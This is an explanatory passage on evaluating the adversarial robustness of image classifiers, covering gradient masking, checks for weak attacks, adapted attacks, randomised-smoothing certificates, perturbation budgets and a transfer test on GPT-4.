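A classifier that withstands an attack isn't necessarily robust. The late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard includes four published defences with robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10.

One common cause of failed attacks is gradient masking, in which the network's gradient is zero or misleading even though harmful perturbations exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents a case in networks that read marks on ballots. The researchers let a many-step attack change each pixel by up to 255/255, enough to turn any picture into any other. Robust accuracy should then have been 0%, but they measured 16% for one version of a network called ResNet-20. All the many-step attacks they tried with the cross-entropy loss had this problem, so they worked on improving the attack.

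Numerical precision can have a similar effect. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks are significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, probably because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In the *ADS-C* measurements on CIFAR-10, the correct label leads by a median of 14.4 logits. At that lead, the probabilities that weight the gradient add up to about 0.0000006. The smallest positive 16-bit number is about 0.00000006, so many entries of the gradient may round to zero. AutoAttack depends less on cross-entropy because it also uses a loss based on ratios of gaps between logits, which doesn't shrink in this way.

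An attack can also miss adversarial examples because it stops too early. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) gave AutoAttack more steps and more random starting points on CIFAR-10. Most defences lost almost no additional accuracy, but SODEF lost about 9% more. An attack without access to gradients also did more damage to SODEF than the standard white-box attacks, which should not happen if SODEF's gradients are reliable.

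*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) made the same comparison for classifiers that classify a picture by comparing it with stored examples. Its gradient-free attack, which estimates the slope from the classifier's outputs at nearby points, was weaker than PGD against every type of classifier except the Laplace RFC. This exception made the Laplace RFC's gradients suspect.

These are the usual checks:

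| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Robust accuracy stays above zero |
| Try an attack that uses no gradients | It does more damage than the white-box attack |
| Compare one step with many | The single step does more damage |
| Add steps and random starting points | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Search the budget at random | The search finds a higher loss than the gradient does |
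| Write an attack for this particular defence | It succeeds where the standard attacks failed |

The last check is the hardest to standardise. RobustBench describes adapted attacks as valuable but too time-consuming to run on every network, so it restricts the kinds of model it accepts instead.

The MeanSparse filter passes no gradient for values close to the average, so Amini and colleagues add it only after training. This property could also hinder an attacker who follows the gradient, which is why adapted attacks matter. An adapted attack could compute the gradient as if the filter were absent, then apply the resulting perturbation to the complete network. Without the filter, the two leading networks score 73.71% and 59.56%, so doubt about the filter affects only 1.6 points of the CIFAR-10 record and 2.6 points of the ImageNet record.

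### What does a proof add?

Testing with attacks gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower limit, because each one proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's label for a given picture.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants provides a certificate of this kind, but AlexNet's covers only changes too small for an image file to store. Randomised smoothing gives a more useful one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

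$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. This is the distance to a flat boundary again. Here it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case: no other shape lets the share p fall faster as the picture moves.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy. If the network gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which makes r about 2.5σ. To cover a perturbation as long as the panda's, σ must be about 0.55, more than half of the range from black to white. Noise that strong hides much of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Less noise preserves accuracy, but the guarantee then covers only shorter perturbations. Each answer takes a thousand runs of the network, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier and the L2 norm.

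### Changes outside the budget

A classifier that is robust at one perturbation budget may not be robust at a larger one. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, but 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

A limit in one norm also does not rule out all the changes that a limit in another would. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks separately for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the L2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Under the L∞ budget, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, therefore also attacks networks from the L∞ leaderboard under L2 and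 L1 limits, to expose failures that a test in one norm would miss.

Classifiers are even harder to prepare for changes that no norm captures, as Gilmer and colleagues found when they repainted the backgrounds of digits. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks became better at handling patterns with other shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

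Commercial systems are harder to assess because companies usually keep the weights private. Bartoldson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their own network. It labelled 44.12% of them correctly, compared with about 64% for people. The researchers had not designed the perturbations for GPT-4, so a direct attack could well have fooled it more often.
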